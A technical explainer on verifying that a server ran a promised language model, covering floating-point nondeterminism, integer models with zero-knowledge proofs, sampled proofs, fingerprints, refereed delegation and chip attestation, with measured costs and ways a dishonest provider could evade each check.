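A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, so a chip has to round after almost every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, illustrates the effect with three numbers:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0\qquad\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

On the left, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer keeps of 10²⁰, so it disappears. Both results are correct floating-point arithmetic. The lab also summed four numbers and their negatives, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. In a language model, a single entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms.

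When a language model gives different results for the same input, the cause is usually a change in batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU) divide up the work according to how much there is. With few requests, a kernel may split each long sum among several cores to keep them all busy, while with many, one core can add up each sum from start to finish. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the server is, which a client can't see. Many people blame the GPU's parallel threads, which can finish in any order, but they are rarely the cause in a language model. When the lab repeated one matrix product 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical bits every time.

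The batch can also affect the result by influencing which kernel the server picks and how several GPUs combine their partial results, as *Detent* (2026) points out. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert has limited capacity, so other users' text can affect which experts process a token, according to *DiFR* (2025).

These differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different text, so every later token may change. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. It got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Even the most common reply appeared only 78 times,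 so a client who reran the model once and accepted only an identical text would have rejected more than 90% of these honest replies.

### Making floating point repeatable

The lab fixed this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. If a new token has to attend to 1,000 earlier ones, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 when many cores are free and two groups of 500 when few are. The batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

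The first version took 55 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short replies with an 8-billion-weight model, or 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. The slowdown can be larger on a server with mixed traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which throughput fell by 56% when only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable reply, because all eleven had to use the slower kernels. Its system generates text with the fast kernels, checks the tokens of the requests that need repeatable replies, and goes back if a token was wrong. *BlockLock* (2026) also makes replies repeatable only for selected requests. It does this by fixing the shape of their batches, and needs no special kernels.

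Repeatability is becoming a standard feature. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the lab's kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for training and inference with "minimal performance overhead", so much of the early slowdown seems to have come from unoptimized code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", which looks right for servers with identical chips and software.

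Reproducing results across different chips is harder, because a batch-invariant kernel may still give different results on another GPU or with another software version. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that fixes the order of floating-point operations on all hardware. RepOps slowed large matrix products by less than 30%, and both inference and training of a 1-billion-weight Llama model by around 60% on an A100.

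Reproducibility requires fixing more than the order of addition. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit with RepOps, lists the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a product and a sum with one rounding instead of two. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.01 rounds to 1.24, so subtracting 1.24 leaves 0. The fused version subtracts from the exact product, 1.2423, and leaves 0.0023. Chips also differ in how they treat numbers extremely close to zero. The project generally resolves such differences by making every chip behave like the least capable one.

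Once all this is fixed, F is well defined even in floating point. As *DiFR* notes, a verifier can then rerun the model and check that the results match exactly. But the rerun takes about as much computation as the original run.

### Why proofs use integers instead

A precisely defined floating-point function can still be impractical to prove. To add 1,230 and 23.4 with three significant digits, a chip lines up the two numbers, adds them and rounds the result to 1,250. A proof has to confirm each of these steps for every addition, using range checks or lookups. Thaler's matrix protocol doesn't avoid this work, because it relies on each entry of the product being an exact sum.

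*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) estimates that proving one block of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model for a single token would take about 34 hours in floating point, compared with 95 seconds in integers. The model has 48 blocks, so a floating-point proof of one token would take more than two months.

Provers therefore use an integer version of the model. As long as no sum overflows, integers can be added in any order with the same result, so the batch and the chip no longer affect the output. *Sable*, which Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai released in November 2026, defines such a version down to the last bit. In its main matrix products, weights and inputs are integers from −127 to 127. Each row of inputs and each column of weights has a single scale factor, so all the products in a sum have the same scale, and the chip can add them exactly and round once at the end.

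The definition must also specify details that floating-point software leaves open. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the one with the lower number is chosen. Exponentials come from a table in which each entry is the whole number nearest to the true value. A computer with slightly different arithmetic might round a borderline entry the other way, so the system recomputes these entries to 60 digits.

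The program that converts the original model still uses floating point. It mixes the model's internal channels with a random rotation, which spreads out unusually large values, and then picks the scale factors using 1,024 tokens of sample text. It can occasionally round a tie differently on different hardware, so an auditor who repeats the conversion might get a slightly different integer model, and a different commitment, even if no one cheated. The published integer model is therefore the authoritative version.

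As in SafetyNets, some inputs could push a number outside its permitted range. The function is undefined for such inputs, so an honest prover stops instead of returning a meaningless result. No number left its range in a scan of 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text, or in 160 long sequences designed to make that happen. Someone who knew the weights might still find such an input, and a server could then refuse to answer it. With an open model, the client can check whether the refusal was justified.

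### When a false result passes modulo p

An integer model needs exact whole numbers, but a proof checks equations modulo p. A dishonest server can exploit this because an equation can hold modulo p and still be false for whole numbers.

Suppose p is 31, and a server has to divide a number a by 4 and round down. The verifier checks that 4q + r = a, and lookups confirm that the remainder r is between 0 and 3 and the quotient q is between 0 and 7. If a is 0, the correct answer is q = 0 and r = 0. But q = 7 and r = 3 also pass, because 4 · 7 + 3 = 31, which is 0 in this field, so the server could return 7 instead of 0 and still produce a valid proof. Requiring q to be at most 6 prevents this, because 4q + r is then at most 27.

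The problem hardly arises with a 256-bit prime, because no number in the model comes near that size. The smaller primes of newer systems leave little room. *Sable* uses 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 (about 2.13 billion). The product of two of its 8-bit numbers is at most 16,129 in size, so a sum of 2¹⁵ products can reach almost 2²⁹ (537 million). That is about a quarter of the prime, but the equations that check rounding add further terms, and some of them can reach about 2.0 billion.

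A server could have cheated in normalization, which multiplies or divides a sum of squares by a power of two to bring it between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. A sum of 130,050, for example, should be divided by 4. But multiplying it by 2¹⁴ gives exactly p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 modulo p and so falls in the permitted range. The server could therefore have passed off a sum of 130,050 as a sum of about 2. The system prevents this with another lookup, which allows such a multiplication only if the sum is below 2¹⁶.

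Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. During development, a random search found false values that passed the checks on another rounding step, and Solberg then added a similar limit to rule them out. The vulnerable kind of shift occurs in ordinary text, in 1.7% of the relevant rows. The paper gives a bound for every equation and proves that none can wrap around, but these proofs, unlike FlashProve's, have not been through a proof checker.

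### What a Sable proof costs

The main test used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers, on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU with 96 GB of memory. The prover runs the model forward and commits to each layer's values, but keeps only the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It then works backwards through the layers, recomputing each layer's other values when it needs them. Keeping the full record for 16,384 tokens would take several terabytes of memory.

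| Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Compared with running the model | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50× | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 45× | 239 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 41× | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 53× | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 17× | 106 MiB | 20 s |

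The checking times are for a single processor core. At a GPU rental price of $2.50 an hour, the first proof costs 6.4 cents. The times exclude the one-off commitment to the weights and about 24 minutes of compiling the software on a new machine.

The ratios in the fourth column are relative to the project's own program for running the integer model. Relative to an 8-bit floating-point version in SGLang, the first ratio would be about 90. The ratio for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, is low mostly because the baseline generates text slowly for this model.

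The ratios also depend on the length of the reply. Each test sequence had only 16 generated tokens, and the rest was prompt. Proving takes about the same time however the tokens are divided between prompt and reply, but running the model takes much longer when more of them are in the reply. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, the published speeds imply a ratio of about five if the server has one user. If it handles 32 such requests at once, the ratio is back above 40. The higher figure is more realistic for a commercial server, which is usually busy.

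On Qwen2.5-32B, the prover is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, partly because its GPU is newer. By the same measure it is about as fast as FlashProve, but it lacks FlashProve's zero knowledge. *Sable* therefore suits auditors of open models, who can accept a proof of more than 100 MiB. Solberg plans to shrink it with a second proof, which would show that the verifier accepted the first one. Only one component of the second proof exists so far.

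### The price of exactness

The integer version is a noticeably different model. The next table compares it with the original 16-bit model and with FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point format. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. "Same token" is the share of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where the model's most probable next token matches the 16-bit model's. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

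| Model | Version | Perplexity | Same token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | baseline | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | integer | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | baseline | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | integer | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | baseline | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
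| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | integer | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

Task scores fall much less than token agreement does. The integer versions of the Qwen3 models score within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. Many of the disagreements are probably between tokens that are about equally good. The integer Qwen2.5-32B picks a different token from the original at 13.7% of positions, but its next-token accuracy falls only from 62.0% to 60.4%.

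However, a change in behaviour may not show up in test scores. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers by thinking aloud step by step, compared with 92 for the original. These answers were correct less often than direct ones, which explains most of the drop in its score.

Most of the loss doesn't look inherent to using whole numbers. In Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys in attention removed 37% of the perplexity gap. Proving that version would take an estimated 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384. On the Qwen3 models, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the gap, without adding any proving work.

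Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that in several large ones, much of the loss in quality came from a different source, the lookup table for inverse square roots, which normalization uses. Making only this table more precise brought those models close to their original quality. The team also found that using fewer bits often shortens a proof by less than expected, so a designer may gain little by rounding more coarsely.

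### Serve the integer model or prove the original?

*Sable* argues that a provider should serve the same integer model that it proves, so that the proof covers the exact reply the client received. The integer model's speed is acceptable, if not ideal. For a single user, the integer Qwen2.5-32B generated text slightly faster than the FP8 version. With 32 long prompts at once, its overall output rate was 42% lower, partly because it took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts.

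The opposing view is that evidence should cover the floating-point model that providers already serve, because clients chose that model and its published test results apply to it. *DiFR* points out that real services use different software, custom kernels and several types of GPU, and that clients may want to compare providers that share no common implementation. A single integer standard would require all these providers to change how they run their models.

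This is a strong objection to serving the floating-point model and proving its integer version. If the two versions had an 86.3% chance of picking the same token at each position, independently of the other positions, a 100-token reply would match completely about once in 2.5 million tries. The real odds are probably much better, because models' predictions tend to be less uncertain on their own text than on Wikipedia's, but long replies would still often differ. FlashProve's looser rule for stored replies tolerates some differences, which gives a dishonest server some freedom to choose its tokens.

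The objection is much weaker against a provider that serves the integer model to its clients, publishes that version's test scores and lets evaluators examine it. The clients then get the function they were promised, and how closely it matches the original is a question of quality. Providers already accept a similar but smaller loss of quality when they serve 8-bit models. Tests of the integer model would have to be thorough, because changes like the one in Qwen3-32B's answers could also affect how a model responds to dangerous requests.

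The better choice also depends on who checks the result. A verifier with the weights and enough computing power doesn't need an integer model, because it can rerun a floating-point model with repeatable kernels or use a method such as *TAO* (2025) that tolerates rounding differences. A client with only a laptop needs a check that takes little computation. Floating-point proofs, at 34 hours per block for each token, are far too slow for now, so that client must realistically choose between an integer model with a proof and a floating-point model with weaker evidence.

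## Partial evidence: samples, fingerprints and disputes between servers

A client who wants evidence about an ordinary floating-point model has three main alternatives to a full proof. With sampling, the server records the intermediate values of a run, commits to them, and then proves or reveals a randomly chosen part. Only the server needs the weights, because the client can check that part against a commitment to the weights. With a fingerprint, the server sends a short summary of the values inside the network, and a verifier reruns the model and checks the summary against its own values. The verifier needs the weights, the prompt and usually a GPU. With dispute resolution, two or more servers run the same model, and if their answers differ, a referee determines which one is right. Every server needs the weights, but the referee needs only a commitment to them.

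### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction s of the work in a run is wrong, and the verifier checks k randomly chosen pieces of it. The probability that every sample misses the wrong part is

$$(1-s)^k$$

If half the work is wrong, ten samples all miss about once in a thousand runs, and 105 samples all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

This many samples are needed because a server that derives the sample by hashing its own commitment can retry in private until the sample misses every error. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts over a provider's lifetime, which would take a machine making a billion attempts a second more than 500 years. Each attempt succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion.

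Sampling is much weaker when only a small share of the pieces is wrong. If one piece in a thousand is wrong, 105 samples will miss every error 90% of the time. A sumcheck proof uses a multilinear extension, in which a single wrong entry changes the value at almost every point, but sampling the raw pieces of a run does not spread errors in this way.

### Proving a few layers

*Seal, Then Sample* splits a run into chunks, about two for each transformer block, and makes the server commit to the values at every chunk boundary. The server then has to prove that it computed a few random chunks correctly, plus the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights has 163 chunks. In the one test at this size, the server proved three random chunks and the first and last in 21 minutes, and the verifier checked the 4.34 MiB proof in 46 seconds without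 the weights. But the text could be at most eight tokens long, and running the integer version of the model took 13.5 hours.

If exactly one of the 161 middle chunks is false, three samples catch it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. One false chunk is enough to change the answer completely. For example, a server could prove the first chunk for the client's prompt, switch to values from a different prompt, and compute everything afterwards correctly. Only the chunk where it switched would be false.

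Sampling chunks is a poor use of the server's time if the cheat is a single false chunk. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all of them. Five of the seven were picked at random from the middle chunks, and they would catch a single false chunk there 11% of the time. With the same effort, the server could fully prove 22% of its replies, chosen at random after it had sent them, and a false reply would be caught 22% of the time. Sampling chunks works much better against large cheats. If half the middle chunks were false, five samples would catch the server more than 97% of the time.

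A cheating server could retry until the samples miss its false chunks, which is a serious threat. In a test on GPT-2 with two false chunks out of 25 and five samples, this took 1.6 attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. The random choice of samples must therefore come from outside the server, after it has committed, and the auditor must accept only one commitment per request. Otherwise the server could prepare many commitments and later use one that happens to pass.

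The server can also pack several requests into one proof. Proving twelve requests together took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. But all twelve share one random sample, so the auditor gets one chance to catch the server instead of twelve.

### Following a random path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces proofs of computation with random checks. The server commits to the value of every neuron (a single number inside the network). The client picks a random output neuron, and the server reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The client recomputes the neuron's value, then picks one of its inputs at random and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt.

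A path works better than scattered neurons because it visits every layer, and related models often have similar values in early layers but diverge in later ones. The path also ends at the input, which the server can't change.

On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the server committed to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client's check took 12 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. The evidence for the path is about 3.4 MB and contains some of the weights, so the method doesn't suit a provider that wants to keep its model secret.

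To test whether a path could detect a substituted model, the team compared the base version of this model with its chat version. The two differed measurably on every path tested. Attempts to use numerical optimisation to forge matching values on about 3.5 million paths failed.

A server could change a single neuron and compute everything after it correctly, a much simpler attack that would usually succeed. A path visits one neuron per layer, so the client detects the change only if the path passes through that neuron, which has probability 1/N in a layer of N neurons. The output layer is the easiest target. Raising the score of one of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens changes the answer, and a single path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge the 1/N limit and leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. Their evidence supports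 the narrower claim that the method detects a server that runs a different model and reports that model's values honestly.

### FlashProve-Next: sampling a floating-point run

Both methods above are awkward for a company that wants to keep its weights secret and its software unchanged. FlashProve-Next, which Song released in November 2026, is meant for this case. The server generates the reply in ordinary floating point and records the inputs of every matrix product and attention step. It then commits to the record and proves a random sample of it in zero knowledge. The design keeps the weights, the architecture and any hidden instructions secret.

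The default is 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in total. The pools are the computation for the prompt, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, few samples would land on a short reply to a long prompt, so a server could generate the whole reply with a model that needs less computation. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

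#### How much rounding error to allow

For each sampled step, the proof recalculates the result precisely from the inputs the GPU recorded, then calculates how far an honest GPU's result could differ from that value. Because each step starts from recorded values, rounding errors don't accumulate across steps.

FlashProve-Next calculates a separate tolerance for every number, based on the size of the terms added to produce it and on rounding rules that the provider has declared in advance. A fixed percentage would not work, because the same error can be a much larger share of one result than of another. Suppose each number in a sum can be off by one part in a million. Then 1,000 + 999 and 1,000 − 999 can both be off by about 0.002, which is 0.0001% of the first result but 0.2% of the second.

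In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest pieces exceeded its tolerance, but only after Song changed a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. With the default, some matrix products kept partial sums in 16 bits. On one model, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two types of matrix product then exceeded the tolerance, by up to 31 times. The stricter setting slowed the server by 1.2% to 2.7%.

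Any tolerance also leaves some room for cheating. With a text of 32,768 tokens, a server that knew in advance which earlier tokens barely matter could skip 33% to 37% of the computation while using at most half of the tolerance. This is an upper bound, since a real server would have to guess which tokens to skip.

#### When an honest server can't prove its reply

If the tolerance is too tight, an honest server will sometimes be unable to prove a correct reply. These failures inconvenience clients and also leak information. Whether a value falls outside its tolerance depends on the hidden weights and instructions, so a client can learn something about both by sending many prompts and noting which proofs fail. Even a failure rate of one in a million is too high for strict zero knowledge, because an attacker can send a million requests. The provider can't hide the leak by announcing an outage,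 because the timing of the outage would depend on the same hidden values.

A provider that serves a floating-point model but proves an integer version has the same problem whenever the two versions choose different tokens. FlashProve-Next avoids the leak only if the chips and software always follow the declared rounding rules. Song's tests support this assumption for particular GPUs but can't establish it for every prompt.

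#### Measured proofs

| Model | Samples | Total proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer prover | 153 | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer prover | 6 | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The first proof took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply, and the second took about 103 times as long. The second ran on a different GPU and used half as many samples. It also needs a random seed from outside. Six samples are enough to test the software on a larger model but not to catch a careful cheat.

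So FlashProve-Next has not yet shown that sampling takes less work than proving everything. FlashProve's ratio for full proofs is about 72 on a much larger model, although the baselines differ. The number of samples doesn't grow with the model, so sampling should compare better on large models, but nobody has published a sampled proof for one. For now, Song suggests that providers prove about 1% of their replies.

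#### The gap in the guarantee

At the default settings, the guarantee applies only if at least half the work in a pool is wrong. Song writes that a provider could therefore skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, on every reply "and still be accepted".

The theorem permits that, but the sampling is stricter in practice because one bad sample is enough for rejection. If 49% of a pool is wrong, 105 samples all miss with probability 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2 in 10³¹. Retries are the main danger. A server that could try a billion sets of samples could expect one success if about 18% of the pool were wrong. Even with 2⁶⁴ tries, that share rises only to about a third. A provider can narrow the gap further by taking more samples, but guaranteeing detection when 10% of the work is wrong requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

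A server can cheat by recording zeros for the work it skips. Any matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros, so a step with all-zero inputs always looks correct. In one test, a server skipped every second layer and recorded zeros, which saved 38% of the computation while only 0.011% of the work looked wrong. Song proposes checking each sampled piece together with up to three levels of the steps that produced its inputs, which raises the share that looks wrong to at least 38%. The 315-sample proof went back only one level. An attack that zeroes the prompt's values from an early layer onward could still save an estimated 70% of the work of processing the prompt, but Song leaves it out of scope as too exotic.

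### Comparing fingerprints with a rerun

A verifier that has the weights can rerun the model instead of asking for a proof, and it can process the finished reply in one pass, as DeepProve does. But two honest runs may differ slightly, so the verifier must decide which differences are suspicious.

TOPLOC, from 2025, makes a fingerprint from the largest values in the model's last hidden layer. It stores them as a polynomial, so the server doesn't need to send their positions separately. For example, if the two largest values are 9 at position 2 and 7 at position 4, the line 11 − x passes through both. The verifier reruns the model, finds the largest values in its own run, and checks that the polynomial gives nearly the same values at those positions. According to Song, a fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

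*DiFR*, also from 2025, lets the verifier check a server in either of two ways. In one, both use the same random seed, so the verifier can predict nearly every token, and an honest server should differ only where two tokens were almost tied. In the other, the server sends compressed values from inside the network for comparison. Song reports that DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen quantized run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time.

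A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a provider substitutes a model on one reply in a thousand, and a test catches 96% of substitutions but also flags 1% of honest replies. Out of a million replies, the test would flag 960 substituted ones and 9,990 honest ones. A verifier would have to look for a pattern over many replies instead of acting on a single alarm. An AUC of 0.999 means that the scores of honest and quantized runs hardly overlap, but the number of false alarms still depends on where the verifier sets the threshold.

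Detection rates also depend heavily on which attacks are tested. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 82.6% for TOPLOC and 96.0% for its own method on Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. TOPLOC caught almost all of the attacks its designers had used, but did worse when the server added noise inside the network or swapped names and adjectives in the prompt. SVIP, which trains an extra network to recognise the right model's internal values, has a published miss rate below 5% and a false-alarm rate below 3%, but detected only 67% of attacks in the same comparison. A competitor of TOPLOC and SVIP chose these attacks, so the results probably favour TensorCommitments.

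TensorCommitments is partly a sampling method, because it doesn't rerun the whole model. The server commits to the values inside the network, the verifier picks some layers, and the server reveals selected numbers from them. The verifier recomputes these numbers from its copy of the weights and checks that they match within a tolerance. On an A100 GPU, this added 98.6 milliseconds to a run of about ten seconds. The verifier needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU, whereas TOPLOC's verifier used 71 GB of GPU memory. Detection on three newer models, with 9 to 14 billion weights, was between 94.9% and 96.3%.

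The verifier in TensorCommitments prefers to check layers where a change is likely to affect the output most. A server that knew this choice in advance could cheat in the other layers, so the verifier must sometimes choose at random. A single wrong number in a large layer will still usually go undetected. The commitments also depend on a trusted party to do the setup and to keep secret or destroy a value that would let someone forge them.

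*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a client can check a fingerprint without having the weights or rerunning the model. The client hides three test tokens in an encrypted prompt and compares the model's outputs for them with stored outputs from the right model. In the paper's tests, honest runs differed from the stored outputs by at most 10.9 on the measure used, while the closest altered model, which had one extra step of training, differed by 471. A threshold of 15 to 20 would have produced no errors in these tests.

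The server can't read the prompt, so it can't give the test tokens special treatment, but it could still ignore one random token. With a prompt of 100 tokens and three test tokens, it would go undetected 97% of the time. The client also needs a system that can run a model on encrypted data, which is far slower than ordinary inference. Even so, one of the team's protocols was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof of one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

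### Settling a dispute between two servers

In refereed delegation, the client sends the same job to at least two servers. If the answers agree, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee finds the first step on which the servers disagree and recomputes only that step.

Take a job with eight steps that starts with the number 1 and doubles it each time. Server A does this correctly, while server B makes a mistake at step 6:

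| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Server B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 65 | 130 | 260 |

Both servers commit to all their intermediate results before the search begins. The referee knows that they agree at the start and disagree at the end, so it searches in between:

1. After step 4, both have 16, so the disagreement begins later.
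2. After step 6, A has 64 and B has 65, so it begins at step 5 or 6.
3. After step 5, both have 32, so it begins at step 6.

The referee doubles 32, gets 64, and accepts A's answer. Each comparison halves the range, so eight steps take three comparisons and a billion steps take 30. B can't avoid being caught by changing its earlier results, because it has committed to them.

A step in a neural network may depend on results from much earlier, so the servers must agree on more than the previous number. In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each server commits to every neuron's value together with a hash of all the values before it. If the hashes match, the servers agree on everything the next neuron could depend on. At the end of the search, the servers reveal the inputs and weights of one neuron, and the referee recomputes its value. As long as one server is honest and nobody breaks the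 hash function, the referee always accepts the correct answer.

Arun and colleagues' Verde system, which uses the RepOps library, applies refereed delegation to machine learning. It works with any number of servers if at least one is honest. It also needs reproducible arithmetic, because otherwise two honest servers could disagree over a rounding difference. According to Song, this makes 32-bit inference on one GPU take 58% to 98% longer. Two such servers would together use three to four times the GPU time of one ordinary server, which is far less than a full proof takes.

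The search also solves part of the problem of ordering a chip from two foundries. When the two chips disagree, even a very slow trusted processor can settle the dispute, because it has to recompute only a single step. But no dispute arises if both chips contain the same Trojan or both servers collude. Refereed delegation also doesn't suit a company with a secret model, because an independent second server would need a copy of the weights.

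### Comparing the methods

| Method | What can go undetected | Extra work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled proofs | errors in a small part of the run | about 100 to 1,000 times inference in Song's tests on a small model | the server can't predict the sample or retry freely |
| Random path | a few altered neurons | milliseconds | the server reports another model's values honestly |
| Fingerprint and rerun | changes about as small as rounding errors | a small fingerprint and one rerun | the verifier can see the weights and prompt |
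| Refereed delegation | nothing, if one server is honest | at least one more complete run, with slower arithmetic | at least one server is honest |

### When partial evidence is enough

Sampling and fingerprints work best against a provider that cheats to save money, because large savings usually require doing much of the computation incorrectly. If a provider serves a smaller model than it promised, nearly every step will differ from the promised model's, and a few samples will almost certainly reveal this.

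Repeating a weak check raises the chance of catching a cheat. At the 1.9% detection rate for one false chunk in the 70-billion-weight test, 37 independent audits of the same cheat would have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 would have a 95% chance.

Penalties can deter a provider even before it is caught. If a client audits a share a of the replies, each audit catches the cheat with probability p, and the provider gains g from cheating once, then the penalty F has to satisfy

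$$a\,p\,F>g$$

With p at 1.9% and an audit of every reply, a provider that gains one cent by cheating has to risk losing at least 54 cents. If the client audits only a tenth of the replies, the penalty has to exceed $5.37, as *Seal, Then Sample* calculates. Someone must be able to collect the penalty, and refusing to prove a sample has to count as cheating, because otherwise the provider could stay silent whenever a sample would expose it.

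None of this protects a client well if one particular answer is very important. Changing one token can turn a loan approval into a refusal. In a reply of 500 tokens, FlashProve-Next's 105 samples of token choices would miss one wrong token 81% of the time, and a server that can retry would need only one or two attempts. A random path does even worse. The gain from altering such an answer may also exceed any penalty a court or contract could impose, and the client may make no later requests on which to catch the server.

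A hardware Trojan triggered by one rare input poses the same problem. The chip may do a trillion steps correctly and then change one number, so a designer who samples its work will almost never see the change. Someone who has to rely on that single answer needs a full proof, a complete rerun on trusted hardware, or a second machine independent of the first.

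## Hardware that vouches for itself: secure accelerators and attestation

Few clients own trusted hardware that could rerun a large model. Attestation lets them rely on a chip in someone else's data centre instead. If the chip's signed statement about its code is true and its trusted execution environment (TEE) protects that code from the server's owner, the client can accept the result without checking the arithmetic.

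### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce valid signatures, but anyone with the public key can check them. For a chip, the process goes like this:

1. The maker puts a different private key into every chip and signs a certificate that lists the matching public key.
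2. When the machine starts, the chip measures its code, which means that it hashes the code before running it. Software usually starts in stages, so the chip combines the hash of each new stage with the result so far and hashes the two together. A change to any stage changes the final value.
3. The client sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the final value, the client's random number and a public key for an encrypted connection.
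5. The client checks the maker's signature on the certificate and the chip's signature on the report. It then compares the final value with the one that the agreed code should give.
6. If everything matches, the client sends its input over the encrypted connection, which ends inside the shielded part of the chip.

The random number stops the server from loading different code and then reusing an old report. The encrypted connection stops it from showing the client a report from one machine and sending the input to another. For step 5, the client also needs to know which value to expect. It could compile published code and hash the result, or rely on an auditor who has read the code.

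A valid report shows that an identified chip loaded particular code. It is good evidence only if the maker built the chip as designed and nobody else has the chip's private key.

### Signing the result as well as the code

The equation y = F(W, x) describes a single run, but a report on the loaded code doesn't cover any run. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, point out that ordinary attestation shows what software a device has installed but not what the device then computes. The client has to infer the computation from the software. If the measured code checks a hash of the weights, runs the model and sends the output straight to the client, then y should be correct. A bug that let the server's owner interfere with the program after it was measured would make this inference unsound without changing the report.

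A chip can sign a record of its computation as well as its code. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator that hashes the weights and the input as they arrive and keeps a running hash of every instruction it carries out. At the end it signs these hashes together with a hash of the output, so the signature covers W, x, F and y. Signing took 4.8 milliseconds per result. An ordinary processor decides which instructions to send, but the client doesn't have to trust it, because a wrong instruction changes the signed hash.

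VECODI applies a similar idea to a microcontroller with 256 KB of working memory, a cheap chip that might run an image classifier inside a sensor. Kiri and colleagues call the signed evidence a "proof of execution", although it is a signature and not a mathematical proof. The protected program reads the camera itself, so the signature also covers where the input came from. Someone can check the result without seeing the picture, which may be private.

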